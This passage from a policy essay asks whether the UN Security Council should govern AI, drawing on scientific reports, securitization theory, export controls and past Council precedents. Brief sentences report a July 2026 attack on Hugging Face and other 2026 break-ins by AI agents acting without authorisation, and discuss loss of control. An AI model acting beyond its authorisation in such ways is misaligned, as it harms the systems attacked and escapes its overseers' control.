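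If governments instead wait three years and then learn the true chance, seven-tenths of the risk remains, assuming it is spread evenly over the ten years. If the chance turns out to be 5%, the measure saves 1.75, or 0.75 after its cost. If it is 0.5%, governments do nothing, for a value of 0. The average is again 0.375, so waiting is as good as acting now.

| Choice | Value if the chance is 5% | Value if it is 0.5% | Average |
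|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.375 |
| Wait one year, then learn the truth | 1.25 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Wait three years, then learn the truth | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Wait five years, then learn the truth | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Wait three years and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these numbers, Polyanskiy's proposal would be right if the study took a year and gave a clear answer. A five-year study would be worse than acting now. If governments waited three years and learned nothing, they would have missed the best time to act, because by then the measure would, on average, save slightly less than it costs (0.96 against 1).

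A study can also be wrong. If a one-year study identified the true chance only 70% of the time, waiting for it would be worth about 0.32, a little less than acting at once.

Most of the risk from AI may come later, from more capable systems. If none of the harm in the example occurred in the first three years, waiting three years and then learning the truth would be worth 0.75, twice as much as acting now. But the measure may also become less effective over time, as Collingridge warned. If after three years it could prevent only a quarter of the harm instead of half, waiting would be worth just 0.125.

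The choice also depends on whether governments can cancel the measure later. Suppose it costs 0.1 a year and they can cancel it at any time. Starting now, and cancelling after three years if the chance turns out to be low, is worth about 0.64, while waiting three years to decide whether to start is worth about 0.53. A measure with an annual cost and a planned review can therefore be better than either waiting or a permanent commitment.

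Nobody has reliable numbers like these for AI. The example shows only that ignorance is not automatically a reason to wait, and that whether governments should wait depends on how much they learn in the meantime.

### What scientists had established by late 2026

Governments have learned a good deal since 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues, which covers evidence published before December 2025. They found robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of risks to computer security. For other dangers, especially those from future systems, the evidence came from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

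Bengio and colleagues found it difficult to judge how much the need for materials and equipment still hinders people from making biological weapons. They also reported that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. These companies took precautions without waiting for proof, although precautions on their own products are easier to reverse than an international rule.

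The report concluded that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas. It defined loss of control more strictly than some others do, as a situation in which nobody controls the system and there is no clear way to regain control. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably not meet this definition, because people could still shut the agents down.

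The UN's scientific panel, whose 40 members serve in their personal capacity, published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, shortly before that attack. The panel warned about loss of control and also found that cyber abilities are advancing quickly.

The panel was more cautious about biological and chemical weapons in the hands of terrorists or criminals. It wrote that studies show AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to make and use dangerous biological agents, but that it could not yet draw confident conclusions about the actual extent of the danger. Its claim about expertise is stronger than the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models supports.

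The panel also found more than 40 types of instruments for governing AI, from laws to company codes of ethics, but little evidence of how well they work. Elsewhere in the report, it wrote that most of the instruments needed already exist and that the open question is how to apply them. That claim is hard to reconcile with the first finding, because it is too early to say that these are the right instruments when there is so little evidence of how well they work.

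Governments lack some information about AI's risks because developers hold it. The panel reported that government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. Waiting will not change this by itself. The panel described several ways to learn more, including independent testing, closer model access for trusted evaluators, and monitoring after release. The European Union will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. A government that thinks it knows too little about AI therefore has a good reason to require companies to disclose more.

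### Where experts still disagree

Experts disagree more about what future AI systems will do than about what current ones can do. Bengio and colleagues thought progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. They also left open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in computer security.

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at about 5%. More than a third gave at least 10%, and many others gave figures close to zero. Answers also changed with the wording of the question, and most of the researchers contacted did not reply.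 The survey is good evidence that researchers disagree, but much weaker evidence of how likely such an outcome is.

Experts who share the same evidence still disagree about the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, contributed to Bengio's report. They can accept its summary of the evidence and still expect less danger than he does, because they make different assumptions about how quickly people adopt AI and how well people can control it.

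The UN panel's co-chairs have also spoken more strongly in their own names than the panel did in its report. In the UN press release, Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. The report has the more limited purpose of recording agreement and disagreement among scientists. It leaves policy to governments, and panel members need not endorse every point.

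### Has anyone done the study Russia asked for?

Scientists have described the main dangers of civilian AI in detail, which answers Polyanskiy's question about the nature of the risks. They can also say that some harms are already happening. Governments therefore understand the mechanisms fairly well, and most of what they still don't know is how likely the worst harms are and which of the many possible responses work.

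Russia could hardly dismiss the UN panel as a Western body, since it includes a Russian, Andrei Neznamov, and two members each from China and the United States. China was among the governments that nominated advisers for Bengio's report, but Russia and the United States were not. Polyanskiy did not say in 2023 what finding would persuade Russia that AI was a matter for the Council. Mozambique's condition is clearer, though "credible evidence" of a danger to human existence is a vague threshold, and such evidence might arrive too late for a treaty to help.

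Military AI is the largest gap. The General Assembly limited the panel's work to the non-military domain when it created the panel, so the panel did not examine lethal autonomous weapons, other military uses of AI, or the military aspects of chemical and biological risks. Yet automated forces that provoke each other are among the dangers most closely connected to the Council's work.

Governments discuss these subjects elsewhere. The Secretary-General has published his first report on AI in the military domain, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026. But many conversations on AI, peace and security have remained "at the exploratory stage", according to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armed conflict and arms control.

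The UN panel plans to publish its first full report in 2027. The report will cover only civilian AI unless the General Assembly changes the panel's mandate, so governments that wait for it will learn nothing from it about AI in war.

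## What are the costs of treating AI as a security matter?

In July 2023, Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, accepted that AI might contribute to wars and that the UN Security Council should respond to incidents, but he thought it premature to see a mostly civilian technology mainly in terms of peace and security. According to the Council's record, he warned members not to "overly securitize the topic by concentrating discussions in this Chamber". He preferred the General Assembly because, he said, AI affects every part of life and the discussion needed a wide range of views.

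### How an issue becomes a security issue

França Danese borrowed the word "securitize" from political science. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory behind it in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, securitization has three steps:

1. A speaker with authority, such as a minister, declares that something threatens the survival of the state, or of something else that people value, such as their economy or national identity.
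2. An audience, such as the public or other leaders, accepts this.
3. The speaker can then take measures that normal politics would not allow, such as suspending civil rights.

A declaration that something is a security threat is only a "securitizing move" if nobody accepts it. Securitization theory is about what people achieve by calling something a security issue, and it leaves open whether the danger is real. For example, traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, but governments have taken far more drastic measures against terrorism.

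Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* that when a state calls something a security problem, it claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to stop it. He warned that leaders can easily use this right for their own purposes. Critics reply that some dangers, such as climate change, are so serious that they need the resources a security label can bring.

The Security Council's procedure under Chapter VII fits securitization theory unusually well. A finding under Article 39 is the audience's acceptance of the threat, and sanctions or force are the exceptional measures. In the Council, AI has not got past the first step, the securitizing move. Amodei made one in September 2026 when he told the Council that AI could endanger humanity as a whole, but the American representative did not accept it. Any costs of the security label so far must therefore come mainly from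 what governments have done on their own.

Most of those measures are ordinary regulations, which would hardly count as exceptional under the original theory. *‘Securitization’ revisited* uses a looser definition, in which people collectively accept that something is a threat, which makes a particular policy possible. An export control can meet that definition.

### Is the danger a rival, or AI itself?

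*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examines 25 texts and statements on AI by American government bodies, technical experts and news organisations. It distinguishes three ways of talking about a problem.

| Approach | What the speaker claims | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Something will directly harm what we value | Secrecy and exceptional measures |
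| Risk | Some conditions could lead to harm | Precautions and safety margins |
| Normal politics | Governments can manage the issue | Trade-offs with other goals |

An American commission on AI and national security mentioned China 696 times in its 2019 interim report. Militarization accounted for 10.67% of the passages that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded in that report, and regulation for 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization accounted for 1.60% and regulation for 20.32%. A national security commission would be expected to write about the military, so the comparison mostly shows that officials talk about AI in terms of their own jobs.

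Many scientists described AI as a danger to all of humanity, while security officials described it as a weapon in a contest with China. The two views can lead to opposite policies. If the danger is that China will build powerful AI first, the United States should hurry, but if the danger is AI itself, both countries should slow down. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that rivalry between great powers was the main reason earlier attempts to treat global dangers as threats to humanity failed.

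### Export controls and access

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, nine months before the Council first met on AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many chips most countries could buy, while exempting about 18 close partners. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule before companies had to comply with it (*Who Does Withholding Delay*, 2026).

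*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that for poorer countries, this approach to safety amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment". In 2023, China's ambassador similarly accused certain developed countries of forming "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing other countries' progress. China was the main target of the chip controls, so it was also defending its own interests.

For Brazil, export controls on chips seem to matter much less than money. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) examined what Brazil and Mexico would need to train their own models. Every option it considered required well under 50,000 chips, a ceiling that experts had discussed for export rules. The bigger obstacles were cost, chip efficiency and, for larger projects, electricity supply. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's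 AI chip clusters and China about 15%, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Most countries could not train a frontier model even without export controls.

The export controls restrict Chinese companies because they could otherwise afford the chips. But the United States would probably have imposed controls even if no one had called AI a security matter, because it wants to keep its lead over China. The controls have also changed with American policy. In January 2026, the United States began to consider sales of H200-class chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

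Security concerns had a much clearer effect in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The stated concern was that the models could help people carry out cyberattacks. Rivalry with China is a poor explanation for cutting off allies, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep selling. If the concern about cyberattacks was justified, the loss of access was partly necessary for protection, although defenders lost the models too.

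The Council had no part in any of this, but it could spread such controls. Its resolution 1540 already obliges every state to control exports of materials related to weapons of mass destruction. A similar resolution on AI could require Brazil to restrict a technology it mostly wants to import.

### Secrecy

Governments often keep security research secret even from their allies. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb for the United States, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear research. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Reuters reported in 2025 that China had told its leading AI experts to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. If experts from the two countries cannot meet,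 they will find it harder to compare what they know about making AI safe.

Yet companies would keep many secrets without any security label. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it cited competition and safety as its reasons for not disclosing the model's size or how it had trained it. But a company's desire to protect its inventions cannot explain China's travel advice, so the security label probably did make a difference there.

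Some secrecy also benefits other countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of an American rule that would require companies to protect their models from Chinese spies. The same protection would also keep the models away from terrorists and criminals.

### Talk of a race

If leaders keep saying that they are in an AI race, their rivals may start competing. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned early that such talk could encourage developers to neglect safety and could make conflict more likely.

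Something similar happened with missiles. During the 1960 American election campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the decade. The Soviet Union then built up its own forces. The two countries were already rivals and would have built many missiles anyway, but the mistaken belief in a gap made it harder for American politicians to argue for fewer.

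Much of the talk of an AI race between the United States and China comes from the American side. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They warn that a race could leave the United States behind, start a war, or end with nobody in control of the technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the story of a race between the two countries began as a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. On this view, the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. But those companies would compete for customers and investors even if no politician ever mentioned China.

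The same work quotes an account in which Biden's officials said privately that they planned every move on AI to keep China from getting ahead. Biden's public order on AI was mostly about risks and regulation. If the account is accurate, rivalry was shaping American policy even when the official language was mild. Studies that count words in official documents would not detect this.

Talk of an AI race can also do harm by giving politicians and companies an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that such talk has weakened rules at home and reduced international initiatives to statements of principle. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, see the same problem in military AI, where they argue that AI companies and some safety organisations have used the supposed arms race to justify lower safety standards than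 other defence systems must meet. They also object that these groups are deciding how much risk is acceptable, instead of leaving that to a democratic process.

This is a good reason for politicians to be careful about presenting AI as a contest with China, but a weaker reason to keep AI out of the Council. Several speakers there in September 2026 presented AI itself as the danger and asked for common rules. A Council meeting could still turn into another argument between rivals, as happened to some extent in 2023, when Polyanskiy made accusations against American intelligence services.

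### Bias, work and rights

Many people worry that dramatic warnings distract from harm that AI is already doing. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that governments set up task forces on hypothetical future systems while the laws that protect workers and limit surveillance are increasingly inadequate. *The LLM Mirage* argues that people in poorer countries may have more to fear from imported policing and identification systems than from a frontier model.

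The best available evidence suggests that the public can worry about both catastrophic risks and immediate harms from AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three survey experiments with about 10,800 people. Reading headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation. Similarly, the United States, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates all raised bias or discrimination at the Council's first meeting on AI. But officials have limited time and money, and the experiments did not measure how they divide them.

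The Trump administration has also used security arguments against rules on bias. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state laws on AI. It described a race with adversaries for supremacy and criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. The administration also opposed many anti-discrimination programmes unrelated to AI, so it probably would have disliked the Colorado law even without security concerns.

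The danger to rights may be greatest where governments use AI to watch their own people. *Securitising AI* studies the Arab states of the Gulf, where official plans and surveillance systems serve both to modernise the country and to keep the current rulers in power. These governments monitored their opponents long before modern AI, so treating AI as a security matter did not create the practice, though it may help to justify it.

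A Council decision could give such governments another justification. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council adopted resolution 1373, which required every state to make terrorism a serious crime but did not define terrorism. Some governments then used broad new laws against critics and political opponents. Many had already been repressive, but they could now say they were carrying out a UN obligation. A resolution that required states to stop "malicious AI" without defining it could be misused in the same way. The precedent of resolution 1373 supports Brazil's warning more strongly than anything that has happened with AI so far.

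### Would silence keep AI civilian?

One reply to Brazil is that the most powerful states already treat AI as a security matter, and would continue to do so even if diplomats at the UN stopped discussing it. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) argues that China's central government treats AI this way to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. The American military uses AI in its operations.

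Silence in the Council could even leave the subject to defence ministries, which have less reason to consider other countries' safety. Brazil, however, was asking only for most of the discussion to take place elsewhere, and it expected AI's military uses to affect peace. The reply is therefore stronger against a government that wants to keep AI off the security agenda altogether.

### Security as a reason for restraint

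Governments sometimes give up a weapon because they think it makes them less safe. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute his decision to national security concerns, since the programme risked helping adversaries develop such weapons too. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that governments could respond to AI in a similar way, first protecting themselves from a shared danger, such as AI that helps terrorists make pathogens, and later agreeing on common rules.

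*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that groups of states such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinate controls on sensitive exports, have helped keep catastrophes with weapons of mass destruction rare. It is hard to know how many catastrophes would have happened without these groups. As with chip controls, a drawback is that states outside the groups have often complained that members keep useful technology for themselves.

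The history of biological weapons also offers only limited encouragement. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention and then secretly expanded its programme, and the treaty had no inspectors who could have discovered this. Nixon could give up germ weapons without losing much because the United States had nuclear weapons. AI is much more valuable to armies and to the economy, so governments will be far less willing to give it up. They would lose little by agreeing not to use it to make pathogens, so the convention is a better precedent for a narrow ban of that kind than for a general limit on AI.

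Governments can adopt many useful measures without treating AI as a security matter. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that makers of medicines and aircraft already have to report test results to regulators, and that governments could require the same of AI developers through normal politics. They prefer to describe AI as a risk to manage because this makes cooperation easier than naming an enemy. But constant talk of risk may lead people to accept permanent surveillance as normal.

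## What happened when the Council took up disease, climate change and cyber operations?

Governments argued about what belongs in the Security Council long before they argued about AI. Since 2000 its members have taken up HIV/AIDS, Ebola, climate change, cyber operations, terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction to private groups. The Council has acted on subjects other than armed conflict, contrary to what opponents of a wider agenda sometimes claim. But the results have been very uneven, which weakens supporters' usual assumption that taking up a general subject achieves something.

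### HIV/AIDS

In January 2000, while the United States held its presidency, the Council discussed the effect of AIDS on peace and security in Africa. In July it unanimously adopted resolution 1308, which the United States had sponsored. The British ambassador argued that the epidemic could contribute to armed conflict by worsening political and ethnic tensions, and that insecurity in turn affected how the disease spread (United Nations, 2000).

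Even supporters of the resolution wanted to limit the Council's role. Namibia said that HIV/AIDS did not fall directly under the Council's purview, and Ukraine wanted the General Assembly to take the lead. *Security Council resolution 1308 (2000)* is accordingly modest. It states that the pandemic, if unchecked, "may pose a risk to stability and security". It asks the Secretary-General for more HIV training for peacekeepers and encourages governments to offer their troops voluntary testing, but it does not oblige any state to act.

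In 2011, the Council unanimously adopted a follow-up, resolution 1983, which encouraged UN missions to include HIV prevention and treatment in their work. In its press release, the United Nations (2011) described the Council as reaffirming its commitment to address HIV/AIDS "as a threat to international peace and security". This wording is stronger than what members had agreed in 2000.

Resolution 1308 probably changed how the UN ran its own operations, since UN missions appointed HIV advisers in the years that followed. It did much less about the epidemic. Peter Piot, the head of the UN's AIDS programme, told the Council that beating back AIDS in Africa alone would cost $3 billion, and the Council has no such funds. Much of the money later came from the Global Fund, which donors set up in 2002, and from an American programme that President George W. Bush announced in 2003. Describing AIDS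 as a security threat may have helped to raise this money, but that is hard to prove. Researchers who later examined the supposed link between AIDS and war found little evidence that the disease had caused armies or states to collapse.

### Ebola

When the Council met on Ebola on 18 September 2014, cases in West Africa were doubling every three weeks, and the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had asked the UN for help. In resolution 2177, the Council unanimously determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security (United Nations, *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)*, 2014). The Global Observatory reported that a record 134 countries co-sponsored the resolution, and that the Council had never before called a health issue a threat to peace.

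The Ebola case is the best evidence against the claim that the Council deals only with armed conflict. The danger was a virus, and none of the three affected countries was at war, although Liberia and Sierra Leone had come out of civil wars only about a decade earlier and members were worried about losing the gains of peacebuilding.

Members used the language of Article 39 but did not invoke Chapter VII or impose any duties. They called on countries to lift general travel and border restrictions, on airlines and shipping companies to keep serving the region, and on governments to send field hospitals, laboratories and staff. At the same meeting, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon announced the UN's first emergency health mission.

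Aid then increased quickly, though some of it would have come anyway. The United States had announced a large operation two days before the vote. The appeal about travel was less successful. Australia, then an elected member of the Council, voted for the resolution and the following month stopped processing visas for people from the affected countries. Canada, which had spoken at the meeting, took a similar step. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people before it ended in 2016, and nobody can say how many more would have died without the resolution.

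An emergency does not guarantee quick agreement either. In 2020 the Council took more than three months to adopt a resolution on COVID-19 after the World Health Organization (WHO) called it a pandemic. This was largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the WHO. The resolution asked warring parties to stop fighting for 90 days, but most of them continued.

### Climate change

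The United Kingdom convened the Council's first debate on climate change in April 2007. Members have since discussed it again and mentioned the effects of warming in resolutions on particular places, such as Iraq and several African countries, according to PBS's *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security*. In 2020 Germany prepared a general resolution on climate and security but did not put it to a vote, largely because the first Trump administration opposed it.

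Ireland and Niger tried again in 2021, when the Biden administration supported the idea. Their draft asked the Secretary-General to make climate risk "a central component" of the UN's strategies for preventing conflict. It also requested a report within two years (The New Arab, *Russia vetoes UN resolution on climate change as global security threat*). China, India and Russia jointly objected that a resolution would create a separate process and "sow the seeds of discord" among UN members (Security Council Report, 2021). Ireland and Niger then dropped a request that the Secretary-General consider appointing a special representative, but Russia vetoed the draft on 13 December. India also voted against it, China abstained, and the other twelve members voted in favour.

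The three governments gave different reasons, which the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* summarises:

- Russia said that instability in each country had its own complex causes, and that a general link to climate would divert attention from them. It wanted the debate to stay in the UN's climate treaty process.
- India said that the draft would hand responsibility to a body that neither worked by consensus nor reflected the interests of developing countries. It suspected rich countries of using the Council to avoid their promises on climate finance.
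- China accepted that climate change could affect peace, but called the nexus complex and warned against securitization. It preferred to deal with climate in the particular countries already on the Council's agenda.

Ireland replied that the evidence was compelling and that the Council would be using only tools it already had. Niger asked why members could adopt a resolution on COVID-19 but not on climate change. One answer is that the COVID-19 resolution asked for ceasefires, which are plainly the Council's business. Kenya voted for the climate draft but declined to co-sponsor it because it saw profound risks in passing such a text without broad agreement. The draft had 113 state sponsors, and Russia pointed out that 80 states had not sponsored it.

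The veto changed little in practice. SIPRI judged that Russia's veto was predictable and that the draft's main purpose was symbolic, to put the subject firmly on the Council's agenda. The Council continued to mention climate in resolutions on particular countries, much as China had suggested. This approach has had modest practical results. For example, the UN mission in Somalia has had its own adviser on climate and security since 2020.

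### Cyber operations

In June 2021 Estonia, which had suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, held the Council's first open debate on cyber security. Its prime minister, Kaja Kallas, was due to chair it, according to Security Council Report's *June 2021 Monthly Forecast* (2021). CADE's *UN Security Council held its first-ever open debate* lists the questions for states, including how to strengthen compliance with existing international law and agreed norms.

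India was much more receptive to the Council taking up cyber threats than climate change. India's foreign secretary, Shringla (2021), welcomed Estonia's initiative in *UN Security Council Open Debate on "Maintenance of International Peace and Security"* and said that threats from cyberspace "can no longer be ignored". India's vote against the climate draft six months later was therefore probably not an objection to new subjects as such.

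The Council adopted no resolution on states' cyber operations afterwards. In February 2022, on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union blamed Russia. The Republic of Korea organised another high-level Council debate on cyber security in June 2024, and members discussed commercial spyware informally.

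The rules on cyber operations have come from the General Assembly, which has worked on the subject since Russia proposed a resolution in 1998. In 2015 it endorsed voluntary norms, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, the Assembly created a permanent "Global Mechanism" for cyber security in 2025, and a UN convention on cybercrime opened for signature the same year. The Council's debates brought these rules more attention, but there is no good evidence that the debates made any government more restrained.

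### Terrorism

On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on the United States, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1373 (2001)*. Acting under Chapter VII, it decided that "all States shall" prevent and criminalize the financing of terrorism. It also required governments to freeze terrorists' assets without delay and report to a new committee within 90 days.

The Council normally gives orders about a particular conflict, but here it laid down general rules with no end date. It took several of them from a 1999 treaty on the financing of terrorism. Only four states had joined that treaty when the attacks happened, but more than 100 had joined three years later. Every UN member eventually sent the committee at least one report.

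Governments changed their laws, although the attacks and American pressure would have persuaded many of them to do so without a resolution. It is much less clear that the new laws reduced terrorism, and some governments used them against critics.

### Weapons of mass destruction in private hands

In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that had sold nuclear technology to other countries. The existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had different members and dealt mainly with states, which left gaps for smugglers and terrorists. The United States had already drafted a resolution to fill them. The five permanent members discussed it among themselves for months before showing it to the elected members, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Security Council Resolution 1540*. The Council adopted it unanimously that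 April.

In the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* (2004), every state has to do three things:

1. It must not support private groups that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
2. It must pass and enforce laws that forbid such groups to make, acquire or use these weapons.
3. It must control the materials, with measures to account for them, physical protection, border checks and export controls.

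Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) noted that this method was faster than negotiating a treaty, but that its effect would depend largely on global implementation. India, then not a Council member, objected that the Council was assuming "new and wider powers of legislation" and asked who would monitor the monitors.

The monitors were weak. By 2016, 176 of the UN's 193 members had sent the resolution's committee at least one report, a good rate for the UN. But the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes a group of experts that may not approach a government uninvited or tell it which risks to tackle first. Only 47 states had submitted voluntary action plans. A survey reached 105 national contact officials, and many of the 34 who replied had difficulty with reporting and were unclear about their roles. In August 2025,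 speakers in the Council called for an end to a political deadlock that had left expert posts vacant (United Nations, 2025).

Resolution 1540 has led governments to share model laws and made their ministries work together to write the reports, but it could do little about a group that controlled its own territory. The Islamic State made and used mustard gas in Syria and Iraq in 2015. No one has used a nuclear or biological weapon in a mass terrorist attack since the resolution passed in 2004, but no one had done so before then either.

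### Why some subjects produced resolutions

The table compares the main cases.

| Subject | Vote | New duties for states | Clearest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS, 2000 | Unanimous | None | HIV training and advisers in UN missions |
| Terrorism, 2001 | Unanimous | Pass laws, freeze assets, report | New laws almost everywhere, some open to abuse |
| Weapons of mass destruction, 2004 | Unanimous | Pass laws, control materials | Many new laws, weak follow-up |
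| Ebola, 2014 | Unanimous | None | More aid, but some new travel bans |
| Cyber operations, 2021 | No vote | None | More attention to the Assembly's norms |
| Climate change, 2021 | 12–2–1, vetoed | None proposed | References in country resolutions continued |

Any permanent member can veto a resolution, so saying that they agreed explains little unless we know why. They did not simply reject the more demanding texts. The climate draft, which failed, mainly asked for planning and a report, while resolution 1540 required every government to have suitable laws.

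An emergency clearly helped bring about Council action in 2001 and 2014. The drafters of resolution 1540 had already started work when Khan's confession gave them a timely example. But no single event prompted the Council to act on HIV/AIDS.

Whether another body was already handling an issue mattered less than Russia and India suggested in 2021. The Council acted on Ebola although the WHO was already leading the response, and on weapons of mass destruction although three treaties already covered them. Resolution 1540 addressed the overlap in one paragraph, which states that nothing in the resolution alters states' rights and obligations under those treaties. The existence of another body gives opponents of Council action a respectable argument, but it has not stopped the permanent members when they wanted to act.

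The binding resolutions differed from the failures most clearly in whom they targeted. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 targeted terrorists and smugglers, whom nearly every government was willing to oppose, at least in public. Resolution 1540 did not restrict the permanent members' nuclear arsenals. Rules on cyber operations would restrict the permanent members' intelligence services, and a climate resolution might have led to demands on their economies. There are too few cases to show that this explains the outcomes, but the pattern fits what has happened on AI so far.

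### Where AI fits

Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* reports that on 11 September 2026 the Council, including the United States and Russia, unanimously agreed a statement that it must "establish an effective system to counter terrorist use of new technologies", including AI. Prokerala calls it a press statement, though Global Issues had expected a presidential statement. When Slovenia initiated a statement on AI and peace in general in December 2025, only Denmark, France and Greece supported it. The four countries promised to follow AI's implications for the Council's work but took no position on who should govern AI. The difference may suggest that Council members agree more readily on terrorist use of AI than on AI in general, but it is not clear how many other members Slovenia asked.

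Of the threats AI might pose, terrorists using it to make a pathogen is the closest match to resolution 1540, which may already apply in one respect. The resolution requires states to control technology that could be used to design or produce biological weapons, if a treaty, an export-control arrangement or a national control list covers that technology. A government could put a dangerous biological model on its list, and would then have to secure it and control its export. A duty to protect dangerous materials from theft also makes sense for the files of a powerful model.

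Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, argues that the resolution does not account for intangible AI technologies with both civilian and military uses. This is too strong for AI that helps with biological weapons, because the definition includes technology as well as materials. But she is right about AI weapons that carry ordinary explosives. Punzi (2024) gives kamikaze drones as an example of AI's destructive uses, but the resolution covers unmanned systems only if they are specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

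The comparison with resolution 1540 also fails in practical ways. Customs officers cannot stop a model that people have already downloaded, as they can a shipment of centrifuge parts. Millions of people have good reasons to use a chatbot, which is true of hardly any private buyer of nerve gas. Unlike Khan, who knew what he was selling, a company whose model helps a terrorist may have known nothing about it and broken no rule.

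Other dangers from AI look more like climate change. An AI race and widespread disinformation could each make many conflicts somewhat worse, but it would be hard to show that either caused a particular war. Polyanskiy's denial of a general link between AI and international peace and security, and Brazil's warning against securitizing AI, also resemble the objections Russia and China raised about climate change.

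Greenhouse gases come from every country and from billions of sources, whereas a few companies build the frontier AI models. States already had a climate treaty with nearly universal membership, but they have nothing comparable for AI, so the argument that another forum should handle the subject is weaker for AI. The voting would also differ, because China is more favourable to a Council role on AI than it was on climate, and the United States, which voted for the climate draft, might now join Russia in vetoing a draft on AI.

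Military AI is most like cyber operations, because the permanent members use both and want to keep doing so. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) says the Council was built to respond when actors can be identified and conduct can be attributed to them, which AI can make harder. It finds that the permanent members agree too little to create a new AI body or agenda item. It suggests, among other things, that the Council consider AI in its work on particular countries, roughly as it has done with climate change.

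Ebola is the nearest precedent for AI agents that act without authorisation. In both cases, no government wants an incident, the country where it starts may need help, and its neighbours need to hear about it quickly. But when the Council took up Ebola in 2014, more than 2,600 people had already died and three presidents had asked the UN to act. The International Health Regulations also required governments to notify the WHO of certain outbreaks. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents caused no such emergency, and no similar rules cover them.

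## Is the Security Council the right body?

A government can believe that AI threatens peace and still want a body other than the Security Council to deal with it. Ghana took roughly this position in July 2023. According to the UN Security Council record, its representative compared AI weapons with the nuclear arms race, in which each country's advance led others to try to offset it, but he thought the wider UN membership should draw up the principles. Conversely, someone who considers AI no worse than other technologies may see no harm in the Council hearing about it once a year. The choice of body depends on what each one can do and which governments sit in it.

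### Powers that no other body has

The Council can bind all 193 UN members, including those that object, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join it, and joining can take years. Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction, for example, applied to every state from the day of the vote.

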